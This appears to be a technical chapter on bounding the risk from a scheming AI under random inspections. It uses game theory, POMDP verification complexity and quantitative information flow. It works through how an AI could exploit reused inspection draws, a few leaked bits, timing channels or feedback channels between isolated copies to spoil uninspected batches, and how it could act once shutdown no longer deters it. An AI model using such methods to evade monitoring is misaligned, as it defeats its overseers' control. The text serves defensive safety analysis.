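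A building block that Aspnes describes shows where the gap comes from. The n processes share a single memory cell, which starts empty. A process that finds the cell empty writes its own value there with probability 1/(2n) on its first try, and otherwise performs a dummy operation that changes nothing. The probability of writing doubles with each further try. A process that finds a value in the cell adopts it. The processes all agree if they all read the first value written before any other process writes.

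An adaptive adversary can prevent this. It pauses one process just before it writes, then does the same with a second process that has a different value. The cell is still empty, so both have already committed to writing. The adversary lets the first process write its value and read it back, then lets the second do the same, so the two adopt different values. An oblivious adversary can't tell a write from a dummy operation, so it doesn't know when to pause a process. The processes then agree with at least some constant probability, however many there are. If they fail to agree, they can try again.

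*Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* (Efron, 2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which n participants exchange messages in rounds and the adversary can take control of up to t of them and make them send anything. If the adversary has to choose its participants before anyone makes a random choice, a protocol from 2006 reaches agreement in about log n rounds on average. This holds even if the adversary then sees every message and coin toss, provided it controls somewhat less than a third of the participants. If the adversary can instead choose whom to corrupt after seeing the coin tosses, Efron proves that every protocol needs a number of rounds at least proportional to t²/(n log n), which is nearly proportional to n when t is a quarter of n. For deterministic protocols, the two adversaries are equally powerful,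 in line with the replay argument.

Efron's proof also shows that an adversary that sees the draws as they come in can make an unlikely event certain by replacing the few that would lead away from it. This works for any event determined by the messages of a fixed number of rounds. If the event has probability p without interference, the adversary can guarantee it by corrupting, on average, a number of participants proportional to √(n log(1/p)). With a million participants and a one-in-a-million event, the square root is about 3,700, or less than 0.4% of the participants, before the constant factor. An analyst can therefore dismiss such an event as a one-in-a-million accident only if the adversary can't see the draws in time.

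Efron calls an adversary between these two "late" if it sees the messages and coin tosses only after a fixed number of rounds. The AI that learned in the evening which batch the defence had skipped was a late adversary. The delay protected the defence completely when it made a fresh draw each day, but only on the first day when it reused the draw.

### Online algorithms and the strongest adversary

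The distinction between adversaries that see random choices and those that don't is also central to the study of online algorithms, which have to handle each request before the next arrives. A standard example is managing a computer's cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of a few pages from a larger one. When a program requests a page that isn't in the cache, the computer has to fetch it and evict another, which the algorithm chooses.

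*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a cache that holds one of two pages. After each miss, the algorithm decides at random which page to keep. An adversary that sees the cache can request the missing page every time, so all n requests miss. An adversary that can't see it guesses right with probability 1/2 each time, so the probability that all n requests miss is 1/2ⁿ. For ten requests, that is 1/1,024, compared with 1 for the adversary that sees the cache. The paper develops a logic for proving such bounds, which Chen and colleagues checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

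For larger problems, researchers compare the algorithm's cost with the lowest cost achievable with all the requests known in advance. An algorithm has competitive ratio c if its cost is at most c times this benchmark, plus a constant. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes three adversaries. The oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but must fix all its requests before the algorithm makes any random choices. The adaptive online adversary sees each answer before making its next request, but it must serve its own requests as it goes, and its cost replaces the benchmark. The adaptive offline adversary also sees each answer, but it serves its own requests at the end, at the lowest possible cost. None of the three can see future random choices.

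For a cache that holds K pages, no deterministic algorithm has a competitive ratio below K. Against an oblivious adversary, a randomised algorithm can achieve a ratio of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which grows logarithmically with K. For K = 100, this is about 5.2, compared with at least 100 for any deterministic algorithm.

This advantage disappears against the adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if some randomised algorithm achieves a ratio c against every adversary of this kind, then some deterministic algorithm does too. They treat the problem as a game in which one player makes requests and the other answers them, and the requester wins by pushing the cost above the limit set by c. A strategy that won against every deterministic algorithm would also beat the randomised algorithm on average, because a randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic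 ones. That would contradict the assumption, so the requester has no winning strategy. In a game like this, with finitely many possible answers to each request, the answerer can then always reply in a way that leaves the requester without a winning strategy. Those replies make up a deterministic algorithm with ratio c.

The theorem guarantees that the deterministic algorithm exists but doesn't show how to find it. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game in which a randomized computer program can achieve a ratio of 1, but no deterministic program achieves a finite ratio. Randomness can therefore still help an algorithm's designer even when it offers no protection in principle.

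The adaptive online adversary lies in between. If a randomised algorithm has ratio c against this adversary and some randomised algorithm has ratio d against the oblivious one, then some deterministic algorithm has ratio c · d. In the cache example with K = 100, c · d must therefore be at least 100. Since d can be as low as 5.2, c is at least 19. Letting the adversary react to past answers raises the best achievable ratio from about 5 to at least 19, even though the adversary can't see the future.

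An adversary that fixes its moves in advance can still benefit from a random draw that affects how often it moves. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a program tosses a coin and asks the adversary to guess the result. If the coin lands 0, the program asks for an extra number before the guess. If it lands 1, the program asks for the guess immediately. The adversary has written the list "1, 0" in advance and reads out the next entry whenever the program asks for a number. When the coin is 1, the guess is the first entry, 1. When the coin is 0, the extra question uses up the first entry, so the guess is 0. The adversary is right every time without seeing the coin. A defence that asks an AI for extra documents only when it has selected a batch for inspection would reveal its draw in the same way. To keep the draw hidden, the defence has to ask the same questions whichever batch it has selected.

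## The cost of computing with information limits

Hiding information from an adversary leaves it with fewer strategies but makes the best one much harder to find. The following example is small enough to solve for both adversary models.

The defence can watch only one of two machines, A and B, and tosses a fair coin at the start to choose which. The AI can attack either machine. An attack on the unwatched machine does damage with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails, while an attack on the watched machine always fails. Before attacking, the AI can probe as often as it likes. Each probe exposes the AI with probability 0.1. Otherwise it gives a hint about which machine is unwatched, and the hint is right with probability 0.8. The operators shut the AI down if a probe exposes it or an attack fails.

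### Linear programming for an omniscient adversary

Let x(A) be the greatest probability of harm once the coin has left machine A unwatched, x(B) the same for machine B, and x(start) the greatest probability before the toss. The value of a state is at least the value of every action available there, so

x(start) ≥ 0.5 · x(A) + 0.5 · x(B),

x(A) ≥ 0.5 (attack A), x(A) ≥ 0 (attack B), x(A) ≥ 0.9 · x(A) (probe),

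and x(B) satisfies the same three inequalities with the machines swapped. Larger numbers, such as 0.7 for all three unknowns, also satisfy the inequalities, so we need the smallest solution, which is 0.5 for each. An omniscient AI therefore does harm with probability 0.5.

Minimising a sum subject to inequalities of this kind is called linear programming. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives the linear program for any finite MDP, with one inequality for each action in every state whose value is not already known to be 0 or 1. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Problems with this property make up the class P.

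In practice, value iteration is often faster. It starts from rough values and repeatedly applies the equation for x(s) from the first section until the values settle. Storm, the program that Volk and colleagues describe, took 0.015 seconds to find the best chance of winning a children's board game with 22,469 states. The answer was 0.63, but when they loosened the required precision from 0.000001 to 0.1, Storm returned 0.58. If that number were a probability of harm, the error would make the system look safer than it is. A safety case should therefore use a version of value iteration that also computes an upper bound. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* lists such versions.

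### Beliefs of a partially informed adversary

An AI that can't see the coin must act on a belief, which assigns each state a probability given everything the AI has observed. At the start, it gives each machine a 0.5 probability of being unwatched. One hint raises the probability for the machine it points to to 0.8. A second hint raises that probability to about 0.94 if it points to the same machine, and returns it to 0.5 if it points to the other.

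Attacking immediately does harm with probability 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. Probing once and then following the hint does harm with probability 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.36, the highest the AI can achieve. After one hint, attacking does harm with probability 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, whereas probing again first lowers this to about 0.39 because of the risk of exposure.

If we treat each belief as a state, the POMDP becomes an MDP with the same maximum probability of harm, but the new MDP can have infinitely many states. Even in this example, a series of agreeing hints moves the belief to 0.94, 0.98, 0.996 and so on without ever reaching 1.

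A limit on the number of steps, called a horizon, makes the number of beliefs finite but not small. An AI that receives one of two signals at each of 30 steps has more than a billion possible histories. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) cites a 1987 proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This means the problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, the class from the discussion of interactive proofs, which limits memory but not time. Known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.

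Without a horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 2003 that even an approximation to within 1/3 is impossible in general, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*.

### Why no algorithm can approximate the risk

Giro and D'Argenio prove a result of this kind starting from probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and read a word one letter at a time. Each letter determines the probabilities of the next state, and the automaton accepts the word if it reaches a particular state.

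No algorithm can always tell whether an automaton accepts some word with probability above 0.99 or accepts no word with probability above 0.01, even when every automaton it is given is guaranteed to be one of these two kinds. A word can spell out every step of a computer program's run, and an automaton can check that record with random tests, so an algorithm that separated the two kinds could also solve the halting problem.

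Giro and D'Argenio turn an automaton into a system with two components. One runs the automaton. The other, which we can think of as the AI, chooses each letter without seeing the automaton's state. Harm occurs when the automaton reaches its accepting state.

Since the AI observes only its own letters, a deterministic strategy is a word chosen in advance. Randomising doesn't help, because for any number of steps, replacing the random choice at each possible history with the best single move doesn't lower the probability of harm within those steps. The greatest probability of harm is therefore the highest probability with which the automaton accepts any word. An algorithm that always estimated this risk to within 0.4 would separate the two kinds of automaton, so no such algorithm exists.

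The theorem is about systems with several isolated components, but only one component in the construction has any choices to make. The result therefore also applies to a single AI.

It also affects attackers and defenders differently. If the risk exceeds p, a computer can eventually demonstrate this by trying every strategy for one step, then for two steps, and so on until it finds an attack that succeeds with probability above p. No procedure can always confirm that the risk is at most p when that is true, because running it alongside this search would settle every case, which the theorem rules out. Any method of proof will therefore fail to prove the safety claim for some systems that meet it.

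These results cover POMDPs in general, but some useful kinds are easier. Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the risk as closely as desired if a player that learns the state once can always keep track of it. This includes any system whose only hidden part is a draw that never changes, such as the coin toss for the two machines. The algorithm always gives an answer, but it may be slow. It generally doesn't cover systems that make a new hidden draw every day, because knowing yesterday's draw doesn't tell the AI today's. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) gives an exponential-time method for a related question when the player keeps learning the full state, as an AI might if the operators announced each draw before making the next.

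### Isolated copies

When several isolated copies of an AI act together, the analyst must find the worst combination of strategies, one for each copy. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more copies, again with a horizon shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

Their proof resembles the map-colouring test for isolated provers. Suppose a floor has 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other and which tile goes in the corner. The system picks two squares at random and shows one to each copy, and each copy names a tile for its square. The copies do damage if their answers are consistent with a valid floor. For example, they must name the same tile if they saw the same square, and compatible tiles if they saw neighbouring squares. They can be certain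 of doing damage only if the whole floor can be tiled within the rules.

The system is small because it picks the two squares bit by bit in 40 steps and stores only how they relate to each other, not where they are. But the copies' strategies need an entry for every square. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems and that the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

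| Adversary | Horizon shorter than the number of states | No horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | P-complete | polynomial time |
| One partially informed AI, or copies that pool their observations | PSPACE-complete | impossible to approximate in general |
| Isolated copies | NEXP-complete | impossible to approximate in general |

Colluding copies are easier to analyse than isolated ones because sharing all observations reduces the problem to that of a single player (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). Some isolated teams are also easier to analyse. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P, including some in which the agents share a goal but don't affect one another's states or observations.

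The analyst could also make the problem decidable by limiting how much the AI remembers. But Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, warn that small memory limits are often a poor assumption for an adversary. For example, a bound computed for an AI with two memory states doesn't cover an AI that extends its memory by keeping notes.

### Searching for a defence

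The calculations so far take the defence as given. Finding a defence that guarantees safety is a different problem, and the information limits that matter most in it are the defence's, because of the replay argument.

The standard method replaces each state with the set of states the system could be in, given what the defence has observed. A system with 20 states has more than a million such sets. Chatterjee and colleagues report that forcing the play into a target state is P-complete for a player that sees everything and EXPTIME-complete for one that doesn't. An EXPTIME-complete problem needs exponential time in the worst case. Their algorithm avoids listing all the sets. If the defence can succeed when it is unsure which of five states the system is in, it can also succeed when it has narrowed them down to three, so the algorithm keeps only the largest sets from which the defence can succeed.

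The same computational difficulties appear in ATL, the logic of what groups of players can guarantee. The table shows how hard it is to check a formula when the players inside the brackets have different abilities. In an explicit model, the input lists every state. A compact description gives the variables and the rules for changing them, so 30 yes-or-no variables can describe more than a billion states.

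| Players inside the brackets | Explicit model | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| See the full state | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| See part of the state, no memory | polynomial time with calls to an NP solver | polynomial time with calls to a NEXP solver |
| See part of the state, with recall | undecidable | undecidable |

The table's entry for compact descriptions without memory dates from October 2026, when *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) proved that the problem is complete for the class listed, correcting an earlier claim that it was NEXP-complete. The paper also settled the complexity of verification for a version of strategy logic that can describe what players know, which rises from PSPACE for explicit models to a class between NEXP and doubly exponential time for compact ones. The results for compact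 descriptions are closer to what users experience than those for explicit models, because practical tools such as MCMAS, a model checker for systems with several agents, accept compact descriptions.

The undecidable cases involve a group whose members observe different things, such as a defence made up of several monitors that cannot share their observations. The method with sets of states still works for a defence with a single monitor. Connecting the monitors therefore makes the system easier to verify, as well as giving the defence more information.

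Limiting the defence's memory is another solution. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem becomes decidable again with bounded memory, even if the probabilities in the model are slightly wrong. Engineers can choose the defence's memory limit, for example by building a monitor with ten memory states, and then prove that the monitor works, whereas a memory limit on an AI is an assumption that may turn out to be false.

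### Upper and lower bounds

A safety case only needs to show that the risk is at most the tolerated level p, not calculate it exactly. As shown earlier, giving an adversary extra knowledge never lowers the greatest harm it can cause. The analyst can therefore give the AI whatever knowledge makes the problem easy to solve, and the result will be an upper bound on the real AI's risk. For isolated copies, the analyst can first pool their observations and then, if the problem is still too hard, reveal the full state and use linear programming. If the resulting bound is at most p, the proof is complete without computing the risk under the actual information limits.

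If the bound for an omniscient adversary is too high, the analyst can give the adversary less information. In the two-machine example, suppose the AI sees the coin only after a certain number of successful probes.

| Probes before the AI sees the coin | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.376 |
| 4 | 0.364 |
| 5 | 0.360 |

After five probes the bound equals the true risk, although the calculation has examined only a few of the infinitely many beliefs. Bork and colleagues call this technique a cut-off and combine it with a second one, which replaces each belief with a mixture of beliefs from a fixed grid. For example, a belief of 0.8 is a mixture of 0.5, with weight 0.4, and certainty, with weight 0.6. The replacement amounts to giving the AI an extra hint that sometimes settles the question. With only 0.5 and certainty on the grid, the upper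 bound r on the risk satisfies r = 0.9 · (0.4 · r + 0.6 · 0.5), so r is about 0.42. A finer grid gives a tighter bound.

Fijalkow and colleagues mention another upper bound, which comes from telling the player the previous state at every step. It suits a defence that draws afresh at each step, because old draws don't help the AI predict new ones. It is useless for the two machines, where the coin never changes, so the previous state reveals it.

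Searching for good attacks gives a lower bound instead. Bork and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-state system. A player that sees the full state reaches the target with certainty. The best memoryless strategy based on observations succeeds with probability 0.58, a strategy with a different first move reaches 0.64, and a better one reaches 0.65. Anyone who stopped searching after the first strategy would have underestimated the risk and could not have learned this from the search. Only an upper bound could show that no strategy reaches 0.7.

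This also applies to testers who attack a real system. If their best attack works 3% of the time, they have shown that the risk is at least about 3%, and a stronger attacker might do much better. Standard planning software can also underestimate the risk because it often discounts later events, which makes the calculation easier but gives too little weight to harm that takes many steps to cause.

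### What current tools can handle

Two widely used programs, PRISM and Storm, compute upper and lower bounds for POMDPs. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), both use a grid of beliefs for upper bounds, and Storm explores beliefs step by step for lower ones. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) notes that Storm can compute either bound separately, whereas PRISM must compute both.

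Bork and colleagues tested Storm on standard problems in 2020, with 32 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the highest probability of the event in question for a player that sees everything and for one that sees only its observations.

| Model | States | Sees everything | Sees only its observations | Time or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repudiation protocol | 125 | 1 | 0.12 | under 1 second |
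| Dining cryptographers, six people | about 70,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 8.5 seconds |
| Drone | 1,226 | 0.98 | between 0.96 and 0.97 | about 3 minutes for the upper bound |
| Refuelling | 470 | 0.99 | between 0.45 and 0.58 | ran out of memory |

The omniscient model is useless for the two protocols. It gives a probability of 1, even though a cryptographer trying to identify which of the other five paid can only guess. For the drone, the omniscient model is almost exact, so the extra computation improved the result very little.

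The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. Storm found an exact solution to the cryptographers' problem because the player can reach only finitely many beliefs, but it failed on a refuelling problem less than a hundredth of the size. The choice of method also mattered. With the grid, Storm had lowered the bound for the cryptographers' problem only to 0.94 after half an hour.

Finding good strategies for a partially informed player can also take a lot of computation. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) tests a new method on problems that include a series of card games with 35 to 356 states. The strategies that the program Storm found for these games grew from 40 memory states to 19,603, and Storm was the only program in the comparison to return a strategy for the largest game.

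Volk and colleagues' board game shows that errors in the assumed probabilities can matter more than limits on information. Hiding how much fruit was left on each tree didn't lower the best chance of winning, because the player could keep count. In a version where someone randomly steals fruit before the game starts, the player can't be sure of the count, but its best chance of winning was still 0.660, compared with 0.666 for a player that sees everything. In the original game, shifting the die's probabilities by up to 1/36 moved the best chance of winning from 0.63 to as low as 0.43 or as high as 0.80. An analyst should therefore check how accurately the probabilities are known before putting much effort into modelling what the AI can see.

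Tools for strategic logics can handle large models if the players see everything. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a checker for ATL\*, which extends ATL to more complex goals. On a scheduling problem with 257 states, the checker took 21 seconds, compared with about 17 hours for an extension of MCMAS. On systems whose runs must end, it handled more than three million states in under 90 minutes.

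They also modelled an attacker and two defenders on a network of five servers, and calculated the smallest budget with which the defenders could guarantee protection. It ranged from 10 to 14 units, depending on how the defenders judged what was suspicious. Since the exact problem with imperfect information and recall is undecidable, they let the defenders' strategies depend on the full state but restricted which responses were available at each level of suspicion. Giving an attacker extra knowledge is a safe simplification, but giving it to defenders is not, because real defenders see less than the model allows and might need a larger budget.

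STV, a tool for players with partial information and no memory, can avoid this problem by checking two simpler formulas, one harder to satisfy than the original and one easier. If the harder one is true, so is the original, and if the easier one is false, the original is false too. Otherwise, the tool has to search for a strategy directly.

Language models can now help with such searches. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) had an LLM propose strategies as short lists of rules, which a model checker then accepted or rejected. The combination gave the right outcome in 92% of cases, on systems with up to 50 states and groups of up to 11 agents. If the LLM proposes a defence and the checker confirms that it works against every opponent, this proves that the system as modelled is safe, even if the LLM is unreliable. But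 if the LLM looks for attacks and finds none, that doesn't put any upper limit on the risk.

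## Adversaries that learn a few bits

An analyst may be fairly confident that an AI can't see the defence's hidden draw, but unable to rule out a small leak, such as one field in a log. Treating the AI as omniscient would ignore the protection that the draw provides, but treating it as completely ignorant of the draw would be rash. An intermediate model gives a bounded adversary a message of at most k bits, written by a hypothetical helper who sees the whole state and has agreed on a code with the AI beforehand.

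### The 2ᵏ bound

A message of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values. As with a hidden draw, an AI that doesn't have the message can guess it correctly with probability 1/2ᵏ. Receiving the message therefore multiplies the greatest probability of harm by at most 2ᵏ.

To prove this more carefully, let τ be any strategy for an AI that receives the message M. For each value m, let τₘ be the strategy of acting as though the message were m, whatever it really is. Since τₘ doesn't need the message, H(τₘ) is at most h, the greatest probability of harm for an AI without it. Any harmful run in which τ receives m is also a harmful run of τₘ, with the same probability. Therefore

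H(τ) = Σₘ P(harm under τ and M = m) ≤ Σₘ H(τₘ) ≤ 2ᵏ · h.

The proof doesn't depend on what the message is about, so the bound covers the most useful message the helper could send. It also covers bits that arrive one at a time at fixed moments, because m can stand for the whole sequence of bits.

In the ten-batch example, where a blind AI does harm with probability 1/10, the best code assigns a different batch to each message. If the uninspected batch has a message, the helper sends it.

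| Bits leaked | Possible messages | Greatest probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/10 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/10 |
| 3 | 8 | 8/10 |
| 4 or more | 16 or more | 1 |

Four bits allow more messages than there are batches, so the draw no longer gives any protection. Silence also counts as a message, so a helper who can send 0, 1 or nothing has three messages, which raises the probability of harm to 3/10.

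To keep the risk at or below p despite k leaked bits, the defence needs a blind risk of at most p/2ᵏ. If p is one in a thousand and k is 10, a uniform draw needs about a million possible values instead of a thousand. A password only has to be a little longer to meet this requirement. Meeting it with inspections is much harder, because the defence would have to leave at most one batch in a million unchecked.

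The bound is useless when a blind AI already succeeds often. Suppose the defence inspects five of the ten batches, so the blind risk is 1/2. One leaked bit raises the bound to 1. But the AI can choose between only two batches, one for each value of the bit, and the defence inspects both with probability 5/10 · 4/9 = 2/9. The true risk is therefore 7/9, which the analyst can find only by calculating it directly. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (Andrés, 2011) defines two measures of leakage. Multiplicative leakage is the ratio between an attacker's chances of success with and without the leak, and additive leakage is the difference. The leaked bit multiplies the risk by only 1.56 but adds 0.28 to it. Doubling a blind risk of one in a million would add only one in a million.

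### Isolated copies with a narrow channel

The bound also applies to isolated copies of an AI that manage to exchange k bits in total, at times fixed in advance. Without a channel, the copies could agree beforehand on one list of messages and each act as if it had received its share. There are 2ᵏ possible lists, so the channel multiplies the maximum probability of harm by at most 2ᵏ. This factor depends only on the total number of bits, but that total grows quickly, since a thousand copies that send one bit each exchange a thousand bits.

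The bound may be far from the true risk. In an earlier example, two copies each saw their own coin and did damage if both correctly guessed the other's. Isolated copies could do this with probability 1/2. If the first copy sends its one-bit result to the second, the bound rises to 1, but the true probability stays at 1/2 because the first copy still has to guess the second coin. If the second copy also sends its result to the first, the true probability rises to 1.

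The checker in the map-colouring test can compensate for limited communication between the provers by asking more questions. Two isolated provers pass 100 rounds with probability at most about 1 in 6,000. If they can exchange ten bits during the rounds, the bound rises to about 1 in 6. Over 200 rounds, the bound is about 1 in 36 million for isolated provers and about 1 in 35,000 for provers that exchange ten bits.

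### Measuring a noisy leak

Many leaks give an attacker only unreliable hints. The field of quantitative information flow measures how much these hints help the attacker. Early work in the field used mutual information, which Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s and which is roughly the average number of bits leaked.

The average number of bits leaked can badly understate an attacker's chance of guessing a secret. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) illustrates this with an example from Geoffrey Smith, in which a system reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. If the secret is a random 128-bit key, the average leak is about 16 bits. Using k = 16 in the bound would suggest that an attacker guesses the key with probability at most 2⁻¹¹², but the true probability is 1/8.

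In 2009 Smith proposed min-entropy leakage, which compares the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after the observation. If P(x) is the probability that the secret is x, and P(x, y) is the probability that the secret is x and the attacker observes y, then

min-entropy leakage = log₂ ( Σᵧ maxₓ P(x, y) / maxₓ P(x) ).

For the key, this gives about 125 bits.

Andrés works out the probabilities for Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it between users at random before it goes to a web server. The example has two honest users, Ann and Bob, and a corrupt user who notes who handed over the message.

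| | Ann hands it over | Bob hands it over | Corrupt user never gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sent it | 7/40 | 3/40 | 1/12 |
| Bob sent it | 6/40 | 14/40 | 1/6 |

Before observing anything, the attacker's best guess is Bob, who is the sender with probability 2/3. After observing, the attacker picks the more likely sender in each column and is right with probability 7/40 + 14/40 + 1/6, or about 0.69. The probability of a correct guess rises by a factor of 1.0375, so the leakage is log₂ 1.0375, or about 0.05 bits.

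The leakage is so small partly because Bob was already more likely to be the sender. The min-entropy capacity is the greatest leakage over all starting probabilities for the secret. It equals log₂ Σᵧ maxₓ P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability of observing y when the secret is x. For Crowds the sum is 21/40 + 21/40 + 1/4 = 1.3, so the capacity is about 0.38 bits. The protocol leaks this much when Ann and Bob are equally likely to be the sender. The capacity based on mutual information is about 0.09 bits. An analyst who used that figure for k would conclude that the observation multiplies the attacker's chances by at most 1.06, but it can multiply them by 1.3.

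An attacker may not need to guess the exact secret. In 2012 Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith introduced g-leakage, which uses a gain function g(w, x) to give the attacker's reward for taking action w when the secret is x. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's best expected gain with the observation to the best expected gain without it. If w is an AI's strategy, x is the hidden draw and g is the probability of harm, this ratio is the factor by which the leak raises the greatest probability of harm.

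For instance, in the earlier two-batch example, spoiling batch A cost £3 million, spoiling batch B cost £1 million, and the best defence skipped A with probability 1/4. A blind AI causes an expected loss of £0.75 million. An AI that learns the draw always spoils the skipped batch, which raises the expected loss to 1/4 · 3 + 3/4 · 1 = £1.5 million. The loss doubles, so the g-leakage is 1 bit. The min-entropy leakage is only log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, because a blind AI could already guess the draw with probability 3/4. Min-entropy leakage can therefore understate the damage when some secrets matter more than others.

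The capacity doesn't have this problem. Alvim and his co-authors proved that g-leakage never exceeds the min-entropy capacity, whatever the gain function. In the two-batch example the capacity is 1 bit, and the g-leakage equals it. The theorem also explains the 2ᵏ bound, since with 2ᵏ possible observations the capacity formula sums 2ᵏ terms, each at most 1. For noisy hints the sum is smaller. The corrupt user in Crowds can make three observations, but they multiply any attack's chance of success by at most 1.3.

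The capacity also limits what an observation reveals indirectly about other secrets. This follows from a bound that Alvim, Smith and four co-authors proved and Mestel improved to an exact formula. Suppose an AI sees part of an inspector's diary and wants to know which batches the inspector will check. If the observation depends on the inspection plan only through the diary, the capacity for the diary also limits the leakage about the plan.

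### Leaks that add up

If the secret stays the same, a leak of k bits per run adds up to rk bits over r runs. If the draw is reused and one bit leaks each day, an AI can wait four days and then identify the uninspected batch with certainty.

Drawing afresh each day makes old bits useless, but new bits can still help the AI do harm. Suppose the defence also never announces the results and shuts the AI down when it catches a spoiled batch. A blind AI then does harm with probability at most 1/10, however long it works. With one leaked bit a day, the helper can tell the AI whether today's uninspected batch is batch 1. The AI spoils batch 1 if it is and works honestly if it isn't, so it is never caught before the last day. On the last day, being shut down no longer matters to the AI, so it uses the bit to choose which of two batches to spoil.

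| Days | No leak | One bit a day, fresh draws | One bit a day, reused draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 1 |

A safety case therefore needs a limit on the total leak over the whole deployment, not just a limit for each run.

Mestel proves that the leakage from a deterministic finite-state system over n steps grows either linearly or at most logarithmically in n, and gives a polynomial-time method for telling which. A system that relays messages leaks n bits in n steps. In Mestel's example of slower growth, Alice and Bob share a resource, and Bob can see when Alice starts and stops using it. She can choose these two times in about n²/2 ways, so she can send about 2 log₂ n bits.

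Mestel describes logarithmic growth as safe in some sense, because it speeds up an exhaustive search for a secret by at most a polynomial factor. That is reassuring for a long cryptographic key but not for a draw with ten possible values. In a thousand steps, Alice can choose among about 500,000 messages, so she can send about 19 bits.

### Reacting to feedback

An AI that can react to what the system does may send far more information than an analysis of its individual inputs would suggest. Wittbold and Johnson showed this with a flawed encryption program in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems* (1990). *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, by O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, presents the program in modern form.

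Suppose one copy of an AI supplies inputs to the program and another sees its outputs. In each round the program does the following:

1. It tosses a fair coin to choose a bit x.
2. It shows x to the first copy.
3. It reads a bit y from the first copy.
4. It shows the second copy 0 if x and y are equal, and 1 if they differ.

For either value of y, the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the second copy learns nothing about y. The min-entropy capacity from y to the output is log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0 bits.

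But the first copy sees x before it chooses y. It enters y = x to send a 0 and the opposite of x to send a 1. The second copy receives the intended bit every time, so a thousand rounds carry a thousand bits through a channel whose calculated capacity is zero. The intended bit is never an input to the program, so a check that the inputs stay secret doesn't detect the leak.

The secret is the rule by which the first copy chooses y, so the calculation is wrong to treat y itself as the secret. O’Neill and colleagues therefore require that anything the second user can observe be possible under every strategy the first user could follow. The encryption program fails this test, because the strategy "send 0" never produces a 1. Mestel also measures leakage about strategies. "Send 0" and "send 1" each produce their output with certainty, so the capacity is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit per round. The defence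 can fix the program by hiding x from the first copy until that copy has entered y.

Clark and Hunt's *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* shows that, if the program is deterministic, the analyst need only consider users who fix their inputs in advance. The replay argument gave a similar result for sure guarantees. For programs that make random choices, passing the test on strategies may not be enough. *Quantifying Opacity* (Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas, 2013) reports Wittbold and Johnson's observation that a system that passes can leak information over several runs if there is feedback between the runs.

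### Finding a value for k

The simplest way to bound k is to count the different outputs the receiver could see. For a deterministic system, Mestel proves that the capacity is exactly the logarithm of the number of different outputs the sender could cause when the receiver follows the strategy that maximizes this number.

For shared storage, k depends on how often the copies use it as well as on its size. If two copies share an eight-bit file that one writes once and the other reads once, k is 8. If they rewrite and reread it 100 times, they can exchange up to 800 bits. For outputs, k depends on how many the AI can choose from. Choosing one of four options carries 2 bits, while a 100-word message written with a vocabulary of 1,024 words can carry 1,000 bits. The bound is therefore practical for approvals and multiple-choice answers but too loose to be useful for ordinary prose.

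Even an exact count of outputs misses information that the receiver gets in other ways. If a copy answers only yes or no but can delay its answer by any whole number of seconds from 1 to 16, the delay can carry another 4 bits, enough to reveal the draw in the ten-batch example. O'Neill and colleagues leave timing out of their model but explain how to add it. *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) calculates how random variation in response times affects the capacity of a simple timing channel. But it uses Shannon's measure, which describes long-run averages, so an analyst shouldn't use its capacity figure as k without further argument.

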